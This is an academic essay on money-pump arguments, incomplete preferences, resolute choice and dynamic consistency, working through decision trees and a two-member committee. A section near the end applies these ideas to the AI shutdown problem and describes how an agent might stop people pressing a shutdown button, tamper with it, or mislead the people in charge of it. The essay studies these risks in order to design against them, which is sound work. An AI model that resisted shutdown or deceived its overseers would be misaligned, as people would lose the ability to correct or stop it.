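*Money-Pump Arguments* considers several ways in which adopting a plan might affect a later choice and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments:

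- The agent follows the plan even when it prefers not to. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the agent's preferences already take account of everything it cares about.
- The agent changes its preferences to fit the plan. If it has to do so to avoid a loss, he takes that as evidence against its original preferences.
- The agent makes itself unable to depart from the plan. He replies that this is an additional option, which the original tree doesn't contain. An exploiter could also make it expensive.
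- The agent cares about keeping to its plans, either through a separate preference about its other preferences or by counting it among the consequences. According to Gustafsson, a separate preference adds nothing, since an agent's overall preferences should already include it, and the mere fact that the agent once adopted a plan is no reason to follow it.

None of these describes the committee, because its preferences stay the same, it can depart from the plan, and its members care only about the outcomes. By the theorem, its plan never conflicts with a unanimous preference.

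The committee comes closest to following what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, under which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He accepts that this never requires the agent to act against its preferences. But he doesn't see why departing from the plan would be irrational when the agent has no preference either way. At the root of Tree 1, the committee rejected the plan to move on and take A-minus only because A was better. At the second node A is no longer available, so that reason no longer applies. Taking A-minus would make the earlier decision to turn down A look foolish, but Gustafsson thinks the fault would lie with that earlier decision.

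This argument shows at most that the committee may take A-minus, not that it must. B is also undominated at the second node, so keeping to the plan is permissible by Gustafsson's own standard. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that an agent can follow the Conservative Approach without violating separability, as long as the approach isn't treated as a requirement of rationality. A committee that reliably keeps to its plans therefore never acts irrationally at any node and never ends up with A-minus.

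Hammond's version of the condition is stricter because it covers everything the agent is willing to do. Under it, the committee is inconsistent because it is willing to take A-minus when the only options are A-minus and B, but not in Tree 1. If both options are permissible in each case, it is hard to see what is wrong with being more selective in one than in the other.

Gustafsson could reply that an agent that may depart from its plan can't rely on itself to keep to it, and so should choose more cautiously at the start. In Tree 1, it can do this by taking A, but Tree 2 offers no cautious choice. If plans don't constrain which later choices are permissible, a committee with preference gaps can choose permissibly at every step of Tree 2 and still end up with a dominated outcome.

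Gustafsson concludes that there is something wrong with the gaps. A defender of gaps can conclude instead that an agent's choices can be irrational as a sequence even when each is permissible on its own. This is the main point of disagreement, and I don't think the trees can settle it. But Gustafsson's own Principle of Unexploitability is also a standard for a sequence of choices, applied at its starting point. It would be strange to accept that standard at the root and then deny that it can bear on the agent's later choices.

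The comparison with sunk costs is also weaker than it looks. People who honour sunk costs usually give up something they now prefer, for example by sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. The committee as a whole gives up nothing it prefers. It uses its past options only to choose between options that its present preferences leave open. Gustafsson wouldn't object if it chose by tossing a coin, which would sometimes give it A-minus.

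Member 1 might still object, since A-minus is worth 3 to them and B only 1. But if the committee had wanted to favour member 1, it should have taken A, which is worth 4 to them, instead of moving on and then taking A-minus.

McClennen's defence of resolute choice is more general. According to Lotito, McClennen held that rational choice requires a principle only if violating it makes an agent less effective at achieving its aims. Resolute agents violate separability without that loss, so by this test rational choice doesn't require separability. *Connections*, a later chapter of McClennen's 1990 book, describes resolute choice as a pragmatically defensible solution to a very specific problem, the dynamic inconsistency of agents that don't fit expected utility theory.

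Gustafsson replies to such arguments that a plan's benefits may be a good reason to adopt it, but once the agent prefers to depart from it, keeping to it no longer serves the agent's ends. This is a serious objection to the drug taker's resolution. It has much less force against the committee, because the committee never prefers to depart from its plan.

There is also the practical question of whether an agent will keep to its plan. McClennen thought of the agent as a series of selves at different times, and expected them to cooperate if breaking the plan would leave both the earlier and the later selves worse off. The committee doesn't always meet this condition. If it adopts "a, then d" in Tree 3 and the coin lands heads, member 2 has nothing to gain from keeping to the plan.

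If the members are people on a board, they may need a binding agreement, or at least a reason to trust one another. If they are one person's aims, none can leave, but the person may still be tempted to reconsider. Huntley and Troffaes point out that someone who picks a plan in advance keeps to it "only by his own resolution". They suggest that such plans may be acceptable only when the agent has no chance to change its mind, for example because it has instructed others to carry them out. They consider subtree perfectness desirable and advise careful thought before abandoning it, but they think some of the conditions it requires may be too restrictive.

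### Memory, foresight and surprises

Keeping to a plan requires memory. In Tree 1, the committee has to remember only that it planned to take B. If it forgets this after leaving the root, it may take A-minus. If it expects to forget, it is safer to take A at the root. In a tree with many chance nodes, it needs an instruction for every decision node it might reach, or enough information about the original tree to work out the plan again.

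The committee also has to decide where the tree begins. It must refuse A-minus if we draw Tree 1 from the root, but may take it if we draw only the second node. An agent that satisfies subtree consistency gets the same answer either way, but the committee has to know whether an option it turned down last week, or ten years ago, still counts. Hammond worried that an agent without subtree consistency would have to examine its past before every decision, and this worry therefore applies to the committee. In practice, the committee can ignore any part of its past that doesn't affect its current options, but it has to check which parts those are.

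To find the undominated plans, the committee also has to know all the options that may come later, though it doesn't have to be certain that they will. Suppose it holds A and can swap it for B, and thinks there is an even chance that someone will then offer A-minus for B. We can draw the possible offer as a branch of a chance node, and the committee can plan to swap A for B and refuse A-minus if it is offered.

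The committee may never have considered that there might be a second offer. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this unawareness, to distinguish it from uncertainty about which of several foreseen trees the agent is in. Suppose the committee has swapped A for B and is then offered A-minus, which its plan doesn't cover. It could redraw the tree with the new offer included and ask which plans would have been undominated. Since A-minus is worse than A, which it could have kept, it would refuse. Thornley's rule gives the same answer and requires only that the committee remember turning down A, so the rule is more useful than a plan when offers come as a surprise.

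But neither method works so well if the surprise removes the option the committee was aiming for. Suppose the committee swaps A for B, then unexpectedly loses B and has to choose between A-minus and B-minus. Thornley's rule excludes A-minus because both members prefer A to it, but allows B-minus because member 2 prefers it to A. The committee must therefore take B-minus. The redrawn tree gives the same result.

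Refusing A-minus now seems hard to justify, because the committee turned down A to get B, not B-minus, and the refusal doesn't help it carry out any plan it had. Gustafsson's claim that the past shouldn't matter is more plausible here. But if the committee ignored its past after every surprise, someone could lead it through the series of twenty swaps by never mentioning the next swap in advance. A committee that faces surprises therefore needs some way of telling when an option it turned down should still count, and neither its members' preferences nor its original plan provides one.

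## Does keeping to a plan amount to having a utility function?

A committee that adopts an undominated plan and keeps to it avoids dominated outcomes, but its members have in effect struck a bargain. In Tree 3, for example, member 2 gives way after heads in return for member 1 giving way after tails. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that members who can bargain in advance will keep doing so until the committee's preferences are complete. If they are right, a committee that avoids dominated outcomes this way will become the kind of agent Hammond described, one with complete preferences.

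Wentworth had earlier defended the opposite view. He asked what utility function, if any, the world's financial markets maximise, and concluded that a market might have none and still be impossible to exploit, because it makes only the trades its members accept. He changed his mind when he realised that traders can also sign contracts about future trades.

### A contract about pizza

John and David have to share a pizza. From time to time someone offers to replace it with a pizza that has a different topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. Their utilities for the other three toppings are:

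| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but as a pair they have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that both sign away their vetoes before any offers arrive. If the two changes then happen equally often, the pair eat as much anchovy as before, with pepperoni in place of some of the mushroom.

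If one change is much more common than the other, David may lose by signing. Suppose that one time in five they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and four times in five they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell propose that David give up his veto only with a probability that keeps anchovy as common as before. Here that probability is one in four.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John expects | David expects |
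|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Both give them up | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability 1/4 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The argument generalises to any agent that prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. Wentworth and Lorell claim that some contract, randomised if necessary, will then move probability from a less preferred option to a more preferred one. If no three options are related in this way, we can sort the options into groups so that the agent ranks the groups but not the options within each group. Numbering the groups in order gives a utility function. Only preferences of this kind leave the committee's members with nothing to gain from a further contract, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization".

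They offer this as a sketch and point out several weaknesses. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the current offer when they trade. They also need to agree about which offers are likely. When several contracts would benefit both, the argument doesn't determine which one they will sign, so they still have to bargain.

Another weakness is that numbering the groups gives a utility function for toppings but doesn't determine how the pair would rank lotteries over toppings, so it doesn't make them expected-utility maximisers. We need a result about weighted sums for that.

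### Undominated plans and weighted sums

If a committee can choose between plans at random, every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, where no weight is negative and at least one is positive. With two members, we can prove this by drawing a graph.

1. Plot each plan as a point, with member 1's expected utility on the horizontal axis and member 2's on the vertical axis.
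2. Tossing a coin, fair or biased, to choose between two plans gives a point on the straight line between them. With randomisation, the available points therefore fill a polygon.
3. Let P be an undominated plan. Both members would prefer any point above and to the right of P, so none of those points is available.
4. The polygon and the region above and to the right of P are both convex (a straight line between any two of their points stays inside) and don't overlap. We can therefore draw a straight line through P that separates them.
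5. That line consists of the points where w × (member 1's utility) + (1 − w) × (member 2's utility) equals some constant, for a w between 0 and 1. Every available point lies on the line or below it, so no available plan has a higher weighted sum than P.

With more members, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line. Conversely, a plan that maximises a weighted sum is always undominated, because any plan that every member preferred to it would have a higher weighted sum.

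John and David's randomised contract maximises the weighted sum of their utilities, with a weight of 1/3 for John and 2/3 for David. Anchovy and pepperoni then each score 7/3, and mushroom scores 4/3. A single expected-utility maximiser with these utilities would always give up mushroom for anchovy. It would be indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni, so it might well accept one pepperoni offer in four.

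*Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) contains a similar theorem about one agent whose beliefs we don't know. Either some beliefs would make the agent's sequence of actions optimal, or some rule for departing from that sequence, possibly at random, does better in every state of the world. The states correspond to the committee's members, and the beliefs to their weights.

Wentworth and Lorell are largely right about a single tree. When a committee can randomise and keeps to an undominated plan, an expected-utility maximiser could have made all the same choices.

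### Limits of the result

Without randomisation, an undominated plan may not maximise any weighted sum of the members' utilities. Suppose a two-member committee has three plans, worth (4, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 4) to its members, and can't randomise between them. The middle plan is undominated, because each alternative leaves one member with 0. If the first member's weight is w and the second's is 1 − w, the middle plan maximises the weighted sum only if 4w and 4(1 − w) are both at most 1. No weight satisfies both conditions, since w would have to be at most 0.25 and at least 0.75.

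If the committee can toss a fair coin between the other two plans, each member expects 2, and the middle plan is dominated. The members have to accept the result of the toss, although one of them will get nothing. Without a coin, we could describe the committee with a utility function that puts the middle plan first. But an expected-utility maximiser with that function would also prefer the middle plan to the coin toss, even though both members think the toss is better.

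The weights can also change from one tree to another. Suppose the committee chooses between A (4, 1) and an improved B (2, 5), and takes A. That choice maximises a weighted sum only if member 1's weight is at least 2/3. In a later tree, it chooses between an improved A (5, 2) and B (1, 4), and takes B, which requires a weight of at most 1/3. Each choice is undominated in its own tree, but no fixed-weight committee would make both. Since Hammond's theorem concerns behaviour across all trees, this committee still doesn't have the ordering he requires.

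The committee has less freedom if it foresees both choices. Suppose a coin toss will decide which one it faces. If it plans to take A in one case and B in the other, each member expects 2.5. If it plans to take the improved option in both cases, each expects 3.5. So the first plan is dominated, although each of its choices was acceptable in a separate tree.

The more choices the committee plans for at once, the more it resembles a fixed-weight committee. Suppose a tree in which chance selects one of hundreds of choices between A and B, all equally likely. The choices differ in how much is added to both members' utility from B, which ranges from −3 to 3 in small steps. An undominated plan can't take A in one case and B in another where B is worse, because both members would gain from reversing the two choices. So as B improves, the plan must switch from A to B at a single point. Someone who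 plans for enough choices together therefore has to act as if her two aims had a precise rate of exchange, even if she denies that they do.

But she doesn't have to choose any particular rate. A committee with equal weights would switch only at 0, whereas this committee, before it adopts a plan, is willing to switch almost anywhere between −3 and 3. So the set of plans this committee finds acceptable doesn't correspond to any one utility function, even if each plan in the set does. Two committees with the same members could adopt plans with different rates for the same tree, and neither would be making a mistake.

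### Thornley's objection

Thornley objects that the contract helps only because John and David use a poor decision rule. They reject any offer that either of them dislikes, without considering what offers might follow. Suppose a committee that uses this rule holds A, and someone offers to swap it for B and then B for the improved A. The committee refuses the first swap and keeps A, though both members would prefer the improved A.

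The full version of his own rule, Caprice, avoids this because it also requires looking ahead. It prohibits any sequence of trades if another available sequence would leave at least one member better off and none worse off. The committee therefore accepts the first swap and can end up with either B or the improved A. It doesn't need a contract, because it already gets the improvement by following the rule.

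Thornley argues that if an agent doesn't know the second swap is coming, it won't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason to complete its preferences. The contract argument therefore requires someone with foresight to set the preferences of an agent that lacks it. Wentworth and Lorell accept this and suggest that a designer could do so, or that evolution or a training process could have the same effect. Thornley replies that a designer may have good reasons to leave the agent's preferences incomplete.

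He adds that even a designer with foresight may gain nothing by filling the gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose a short-sighted agent must choose between A and B, and two cases are equally likely. In one, choosing B would lead to an offer of an improved A. In the other, choosing A would lead to an offer of an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses the improved A with probability 0.5p and the improved B with probability 0.5(1 − p), so its total chance of a miss is one half whatever p is. Making the agent always choose A, or always choose B, reduces that chance only if one case is more likely than the other.

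Wentworth replied that even an agent that plans ahead rarely knows what it will be offered, and that small decision trees ignore most of the trades that could occur. Thornley answered that we can add the possible offers to the tree as chance nodes. That works, but it doesn't remove Wentworth's worry. In the tree with hundreds of possible choices, the committee can plan for all of them, but doing so requires it to act on a single rate of exchange.

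Thornley also gives an example of trades that a complete ordering seems to forbid. An agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for an improved B. If its preferences were complete, it would have to be indifferent between A and B to make the first two trades, so it would have to prefer the improved B to A. A committee with preference gaps can make all three decisions.

The example works if each trade reveals a preference between the two things traded. But an agent that cares only about where it ends up, and likes A best, might also trade A for B and back if it knew it could return to A. With a weight of 0.7 on member 1, the committee values A at 3.1 and the improved B at 2.9, so it could make the same trades. To rule out this explanation, we need to see the agent choose in separate trees, where each choice is final.

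### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen argues against the claim that preference gaps lead to dominated choices. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if they never permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. A committee that ignores history is unexploitable but not opportunistic, because in Tree 1 it may take A-minus, though nothing forces it to.

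His decision rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, extends one that Richard Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley thinks rational preferences can be incomplete and even intransitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Under Bradley's rule, the agent discards every option that is worse than another, then discards anything exactly tied with a discarded option, and repeats this until there is nothing more to discard.

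Suppose a hotel guest prefers a room with a sea view to one on the courtyard and is indifferent between the courtyard and the street, but can't compare the street with the sea. The usual rule for gaps in preferences lets her take the street room, but Bradley's rule doesn't. For a committee the two rules agree, because if every member prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, every member prefers X to Z.

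Petersen adds the test for plans that were dominated at earlier nodes. He proves that this makes an agent opportunistic whether it chooses afresh at each node or predicts its later choices and works backwards. When an agent working backwards reaches several acceptable options, it solves a separate version of the problem for each and compares the results. It can still end up with something dominated if it uses only Bradley's rule, but Petersen's rule prevents this even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards, as it would if someone were predicting the agent's plans.

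### Trammelling

Petersen also considers whether an agent that follows his rule will gradually lose its gaps. He calls this trammelling and says it occurs when repeated choices shrink the set of options the agent may choose.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that it doesn't occur in trees the agent knows in advance. They compare the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it didn't have to choose the hay. Likewise, an agent that takes B at the second node of Tree 1 is carrying out a plan it was free not to adopt. Petersen acknowledges that this part of his case is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

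He does prove that if a tree unexpectedly grows new branches containing only options the agent already had, the agent's choices remain as free as before. If the branches contain new options, trammelling is possible, as when the committee has to refuse a surprise offer to swap B for A-minus.

Petersen shows that this process has a limit. Suppose we can sort all the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but never two from different classes. No matter how the tree grows, the agent can still choose among the best options of the different classes whenever they are available. The committee's four options form two such classes, one containing A and A-minus and the other B and B-minus, so the committee can always choose between A and B.

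But most committees don't meet the condition for this result. If we add an option worth 5 to each member, both members prefer it to A and to B, so it would have to be in the same class as A and B. That's impossible, because the committee can't compare A with B. The theorem suits agents for whom, unlike the committee, incomparable options stay incomparable however much one of them improves.

Thornley's proposal for AI systems needs preference gaps that persist when one option is slightly improved. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing an AI system that lets people turn it off, neither blocks nor causes its own shutdown, and still pursues its goals well. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that can influence a shutdown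 button will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it if the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference. Thornley therefore wants the agent to have a preference gap between any two courses of events in which it shuts down at different times. Indifference wouldn't be enough, because a small benefit on one side would give the agent a reason to influence the button.

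Wentworth thinks Petersen's results don't meet this need. In his view, an agent that follows Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences, so any trammelling happens all at once. If that plan involves keeping the shutdown button unpressed, the agent will stop people from pressing it, even though it could have picked another plan. He argues that, for shutdown, the gaps in the agent's preferences must show up in its behavior, meaning that it never spends resources to move from one side of a gap to the other.

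Another critic gave the example of an agent that holds A and can reach an improved A only by passing through B. If the agent plans ahead, it will always leave A, so it will cross the gap between A and B when doing so leads to something better. If A and B differ in whether someone has pressed the button, this could mean tampering with the button.

Petersen replied that the agent's first choice doesn't reveal a complete ordering, because it might choose differently if offered the same options again. He also agreed that his rule alone doesn't make an agent accept shutdown, and that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions. The result about weighted sums supports Wentworth when the agent plans for one large tree, but Petersen is right that the agent's choices in separate trees don't have to fit a single ordering.

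Thornley's defence relies on one of those further conditions. Under this condition, the agent must prefer one option to another if it is at least as good for every shutdown time and better for some. Resisting shutdown normally uses up time or other resources, so an agent that satisfies the condition prefers not to resist. Trammelling can turn a gap into a preference, but Thornley expects that it won't reverse a preference the agent already has. His defence is weaker where resisting uses up nothing, for instance if misleading the people in charge of the button takes fewer resources than telling them the truth.

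## Asking only that behaviour never leads to an unacceptable outcome

A committee that keeps to a plan gives up subtree consistency. It might instead keep subtree consistency and ask whether Hammond's consequentialism demands too much. That condition, Φ(T) = C(F(T)), requires that an agent's behaviour never lead to an outcome the agent would have rejected in a single choice, and that it allow every outcome the agent would have accepted.

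In *What rationality is* (2020), whose full text carries the title *Rational choice*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed keeps only the ban on unacceptable outcomes. His condition is that, for every tree T,

Φ(T) ⊆ C(F(T)),

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

Suppose a diner is choosing between two restaurants. One serves egg, ham and tuna sandwiches, and the other serves ham sandwiches, tuna sandwiches and salad. She would accept either ham or salad if she could choose from all four dishes. But at a restaurant, she orders ham if salad is on the menu and tuna if it isn't. If she is willing to go to the restaurant without salad, she may end up with tuna, which violates Ahmed's condition. If she always goes to the one with salad, she always gets ham. This satisfies Ahmed's condition but not Hammond's, because she never gets salad, which she would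 also have accepted.

Ahmed represents each decision node as the set of moves available there, and an agent's choice depends only on that set. This builds in subtree consistency, so his framework can't describe a committee that refuses A-minus because of a plan it made earlier.

### What could persuade an agent to change

Ahmed wants a standard of rationality that gives people who fall short of it a reason to change that they can recognise for themselves. His condition does this, because we can show anyone who violates it a decision tree in which she may get an outcome she wants to avoid, although she could get a better one by choosing differently.

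If she foresees the problem, she will also want to limit her own later choices. Suppose a party guest is offered a glass of wine and, if she accepts, a second. She would choose one glass if she were choosing among none, one and two. But given only two amounts, she takes the larger, so if she accepts the first glass she will accept the second, and she will end up with either none or two. If the host offered to limit her to one glass, she would agree, although she could already have had one glass without the limit.

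An agent that violates only Hammond's condition has no comparable reason to change, as Ahmed shows with a search committee. The committee would be happy to appoint any of three equally suitable candidates, a, b and c. The personnel department requires it to eliminate one candidate and then choose between the other two. The committee always eliminates whoever comes last in the alphabet and then picks at random. So C(F(T)) contains all three, but Φ(T) contains only a and b.

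Eliminating c may seem unfair to him, but the committee's only aim was to appoint someone suitable, and it did. It may also seem inconsistent to call c as good as the others and then eliminate him. Ahmed replies that the committee needs to eliminate every unsuitable candidate, and that eliminating some suitable ones as well does no harm. He compares the committee to a policymaker who always saves as many years of healthy life as possible and breaks ties in favour of the worst-off. Someone who cares only about healthy years has no reason to object to this.

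### Choices the weaker condition permits

Hammond's proof of an ordering uses a tree in which the agent can take some other option or move on to choose between X and Y. To derive both contraction and expansion, he needs the agent to be willing to move on whenever X is acceptable. Under Ahmed's condition the agent can decline to move on, just as the search committee avoids c, so the condition doesn't require contraction, expansion or transitivity.

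Consider again the commuter who chooses only the train from {train, bus}, only the bus from {bus, car}, and only the car from {train, car}. Suppose she must first choose between two menus, {train, car} and {bus, car}. She would take the car from the first and the bus from the second. If she would accept either the train or the bus when all three were on offer, she can choose the second menu and end up with the bus, which is acceptable. If she would accept only the train, both menus lead to something she would have rejected when all three were on offer.

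More generally, she can satisfy Ahmed's condition only if she accepts at least two of the three options when all are available. If those are the train and the bus, she violates contraction, because she rejects the bus when the train is the only alternative. Ahmed grants that this is odd but denies that it is irrational, since her choices need never lead to an unacceptable outcome.

Expansion fails in a moral example he discusses. A rescuer can do nothing, save one child and lose both her arms, or save two children and lose both her arms. Many people think she may do nothing or save both children, but mustn't save only one. Yet if she couldn't save both, it would be permissible to do nothing or save one. The unanimous committee chooses from B, A-minus and A in the same way, where B corresponds to doing nothing, A-minus to saving one child and A to saving both.

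The weaker condition also changes how an agent should look ahead. In a puzzle about a "self-torturer", a man can accept an imperceptible, irreversible increase in pain each week for 100 weeks, receiving $10,000 each time. He prefers each level to the one just below it. But if he could choose from all 101 levels, he wouldn't choose the highest, which is constant agony and a million dollars.

If he works backwards, he knows he will accept the last offer whatever has happened. Accepting the week before therefore changes the final result by only one level, so he accepts then too. The same reasoning applies in every earlier week, and he ends up in agony. Ahmed thinks the agent's mistake is to compare only the two results he predicts, when he should ask which of them he would accept from all the outcomes still available. Since he always accepts in the final week, he has to refuse in at least one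 earlier week.

One familiar condition still holds under this requirement. If an agent would take an option from each of several menus, it must accept that option when the menus are combined. For example, a commuter who would take the train when the alternative is the bus, and also when it is the car, must accept the train when all three are available.

### Uncertain events

In an appendix, Ahmed extends his condition to trees with uncertain events and finds that it excludes some violations of the sure-thing principle.

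Suppose the rival farm may close. If it does, the grower will choose between the contract and waiting for a frost. If it stays open, she will sell for 8 in one version of the problem and for 5 in another. If she had to commit in advance, she would accept only the contract when the sale price is 8, and only waiting when it is 5.

Once the farm has closed, the rest of the tree is the same in both versions, so by subtree consistency she must be willing to do the same things in both. If she is willing to sign, she may sign in the version with the fallback of 5, where she rejected the plan to sign. If she is willing to wait, she may wait in the version with the fallback of 8, where she rejected the plan to wait. She must be willing to do one or the other, so she violates Ahmed's condition.

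This is weaker than Hammond's version of the principle. If she would accept either plan when the fallback is 8 but would accept only waiting when it is 5, she can satisfy Ahmed's condition by always waiting after a closure. Ahmed admits it is odd for rationality to require something this unobvious but not transitivity. He expects transitivity to remain optional once trees include uncertain events, but he hasn't proved it.

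### Testing the unanimous committee

For trees without chance or uncertain events, Ahmed gives a test that uses only an agent's single choices. He calls a collection of menus an exact cover of a set of options if the menus together contain every option in the set and nothing else. The menus may overlap. A menu is safe if the agent would also accept from the whole set every option it would accept from that menu. The agent passes if every exact cover of every set includes at least one safe menu.

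If some exact cover has no safe menu, we can build a tree in which the agent first picks a menu and then an option from it, and whichever menu it picks, it may end up with something unacceptable. If every exact cover has a safe menu, the agent can always satisfy Ahmed's condition. The feasible sets of the branches at any decision node form an exact cover of the feasible set at that node, so at least one branch is safe. The agent takes a safe branch and does the same at the next decision node. After each move, it would accept only options that it would also have accepted before the move.

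When A, B and A-minus are all available, the unanimous committee would accept A or B, and it never takes A-minus from a menu that contains A. So every menu that contains A is safe, and every exact cover includes such a menu. With foresight, the committee can therefore satisfy Ahmed's condition in every tree that is built from these three options and contains no chance or events. In Tree 1 the safe menu is A by itself, so the committee takes A at the root.

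Once B-minus is added, the committee fails the test whatever rule it uses for choosing between menus, because the two menus in Tree 2, {B, A-minus} and {A, B-minus}, form an exact cover and neither is safe.

The failure doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose one member of a committee prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to X, and each option has a version that is slightly worse for every member. If the worse versions are close enough to the originals that these two members still disagree about X and the worse Y, and about Y and the worse X, then we can build Tree 2 from the four options and the committee will fail.

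A menu that contains both A and B is always safe, though. With these four options, the committee can be trapped only if every menu with A also has B-minus but not B, and every menu with B also has A-minus but not A.

The committee also violates Ahmed's condition in Tree 3, where chance moves first and foresight can't prevent this. So a committee that acts on its preference gaps and ignores its past fails even this weaker version of Hammond's consequentialism.

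### Predicting a choice and controlling it

Ahmed's argument assumes that the outcomes an agent could reach through several choices are available to it from the start. Levi, by contrast, holds that if taking an option at the first stage leads to a second decision, its sure consequence is that the agent will face that decision. The agent can predict what it will choose then, but it can't make the choice yet. On this view, B isn't an option at the root of Tree 1 or Tree 2, so what the committee would do if it could pick B directly doesn't settle what it should do at the root.

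Levi (2007) argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that an agent can't predict its own choice while it is still deliberating about it. An agent that is certain it will take B has ruled out taking A-minus as a serious possibility, so it has nothing left to decide. An agent at the root can predict its second choice only because it isn't making that choice yet.

This doesn't excuse a committee that ends up with A-minus in Tree 1, because it could have taken A at the root in a single step. But in Tree 2 it never faces a choice between A and A-minus, or between B and B-minus. If we can criticise an agent only for what it controls at the time, we can't criticise any choice the committee makes in Tree 2.

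Levi and Ahmed would also disagree about the host's offer to limit the party guest to one glass. Ahmed would say it gives her no new outcome, while Levi would say it lets her settle on one glass with a single decision, which she couldn't do before. Both members of the committee would welcome an offer to replace Tree 2 with a coin toss between A and B, if they expect to choose at random within whichever menu they pick. Ahmed could take this as a sign that something is wrong with the committee's choices, and Levi as a sign that the committee lacks control over them.

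Treating our own later choices as facts beyond our control seems unsatisfactory. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of someone who is thinking of phoning their mother but expects to say something cruel if they do. Perhaps they shouldn't call, but they could call without saying anything hurtful, and using a prediction about their own voluntary behaviour as an excuse seems evasive.

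The charge of evasion has more force against a single person with two aims than against a board. At the second node of Tree 2, someone with two aims isn't at risk of losing her temper, and she doesn't prefer A-minus to B overall. The only reason to predict that she might take A-minus is that she hasn't decided to take B. But on a board, member 2 may have good reason to fear that member 1 will push for A-minus, and can't directly control whether that happens.

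### How Hammond might reply

Hammond could first reply that, in the search committee case, his behaviour rule describes acceptable moves, whereas Ahmed's choice function describes the moves the agent might actually make. If the candidates are equally suitable, eliminating b is just as acceptable as eliminating c, and the alphabetical habit only selects among acceptable moves. The committee's behaviour rule then allows all three appointments and satisfies Hammond's condition. If the committee insists that eliminating b would be unacceptable, it must care about something besides who gets the job.

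This is a good reply where options tie, but it fails for a committee with gaps that uses foresight in Tree 1. That committee refuses to move on because it might then take A-minus. Its reason is based entirely on consequences, yet Hammond's condition forbids the precaution. As Hammond could point out, a committee without gaps wouldn't need the precaution, but it leads to A, which the committee with gaps would have accepted anyway.

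Hammond regards his 2022 theory as an advance on his 1988 paper. He says it explains behaviour by "the avoidance of predictably regrettable consequences". That idea supports only Ahmed's condition, because an agent can avoid every regrettable consequence without being open to every consequence it wouldn't regret. Yet the formal definition requires that, at every node, the consequences the agent is open to are exactly those it wouldn't regret.

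Suppose we keep Hammond's definition but require only that behaviour never leads to a regrettable consequence, where an option is regrettable if there is an available alternative that every member prefers. In trees with known odds, the committee can meet this requirement from any node onwards by maximising the equally weighted sum of its members' utilities. Hammond asks only that some such behaviour rule exist, so the committee's preferences would pass his test even though they are incomplete.

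But a committee that followed this rule would always take B from {B, A-minus}, although it wouldn't regret taking A-minus. Its gaps would affect what it regards as a mistake but not what it chooses. Hammond can therefore say that even the weaker requirement supports much of his conclusion, since a subtree-consistent committee whose gaps do affect its choices still fails in Tree 2.

Hammond would find Levi's objection harder to answer. Hammond accepts that only the first move of a plan has any effect, yet his feasible set at the root of the tree includes the consequences of plans the agent can't yet settle on.

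Hammond's best answer is probably that he is assessing a rule for behaviour at every node rather than a decision at the root. An agent that can reflect in advance on its behaviour could adopt a rule of always taking B from {B, A-minus}, so it can't treat its later choice as something that merely happens to it. But the same agent could instead adopt a rule of taking B when it had planned to, and treating the same pair differently when it had no plan. Hammond excludes that rule by defining behaviour so that it depends only on the remaining tree. He doesn't show that following the rule would lead to anything the agent would regret.

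## Giving up completeness compared with giving up independence

Many critics of expected utility theory keep complete, transitive preferences and give up independence. In trees where chance moves before the agent does, such an agent must also break one of Hammond's assumptions. It can respond in the same three ways as the committee, by ignoring its history, looking ahead or keeping to a plan, so we can compare what each kind of agent loses.

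### The common-ratio tree

Many people choose 3,000 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but many prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Economists call this the common-ratio effect, because dividing both probabilities in the first pair by four gives the second pair.

An expected-utility maximiser can't have both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first requires u(3,000) to be greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). The second requires 0.2 × u(4,000) to be greater than 0.25 × u(3,000). Multiplying both sides of the second inequality by four gives the opposite of the first.

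Suppose a bettor has a complete and transitive ranking but violates independence. She values a chance of a prize by multiplying the prize by a weight that depends on the probability of winning it.

| Option | Weight | Value to the bettor |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.6 | 2,400 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.3 | 900 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.26 | 1,040 |

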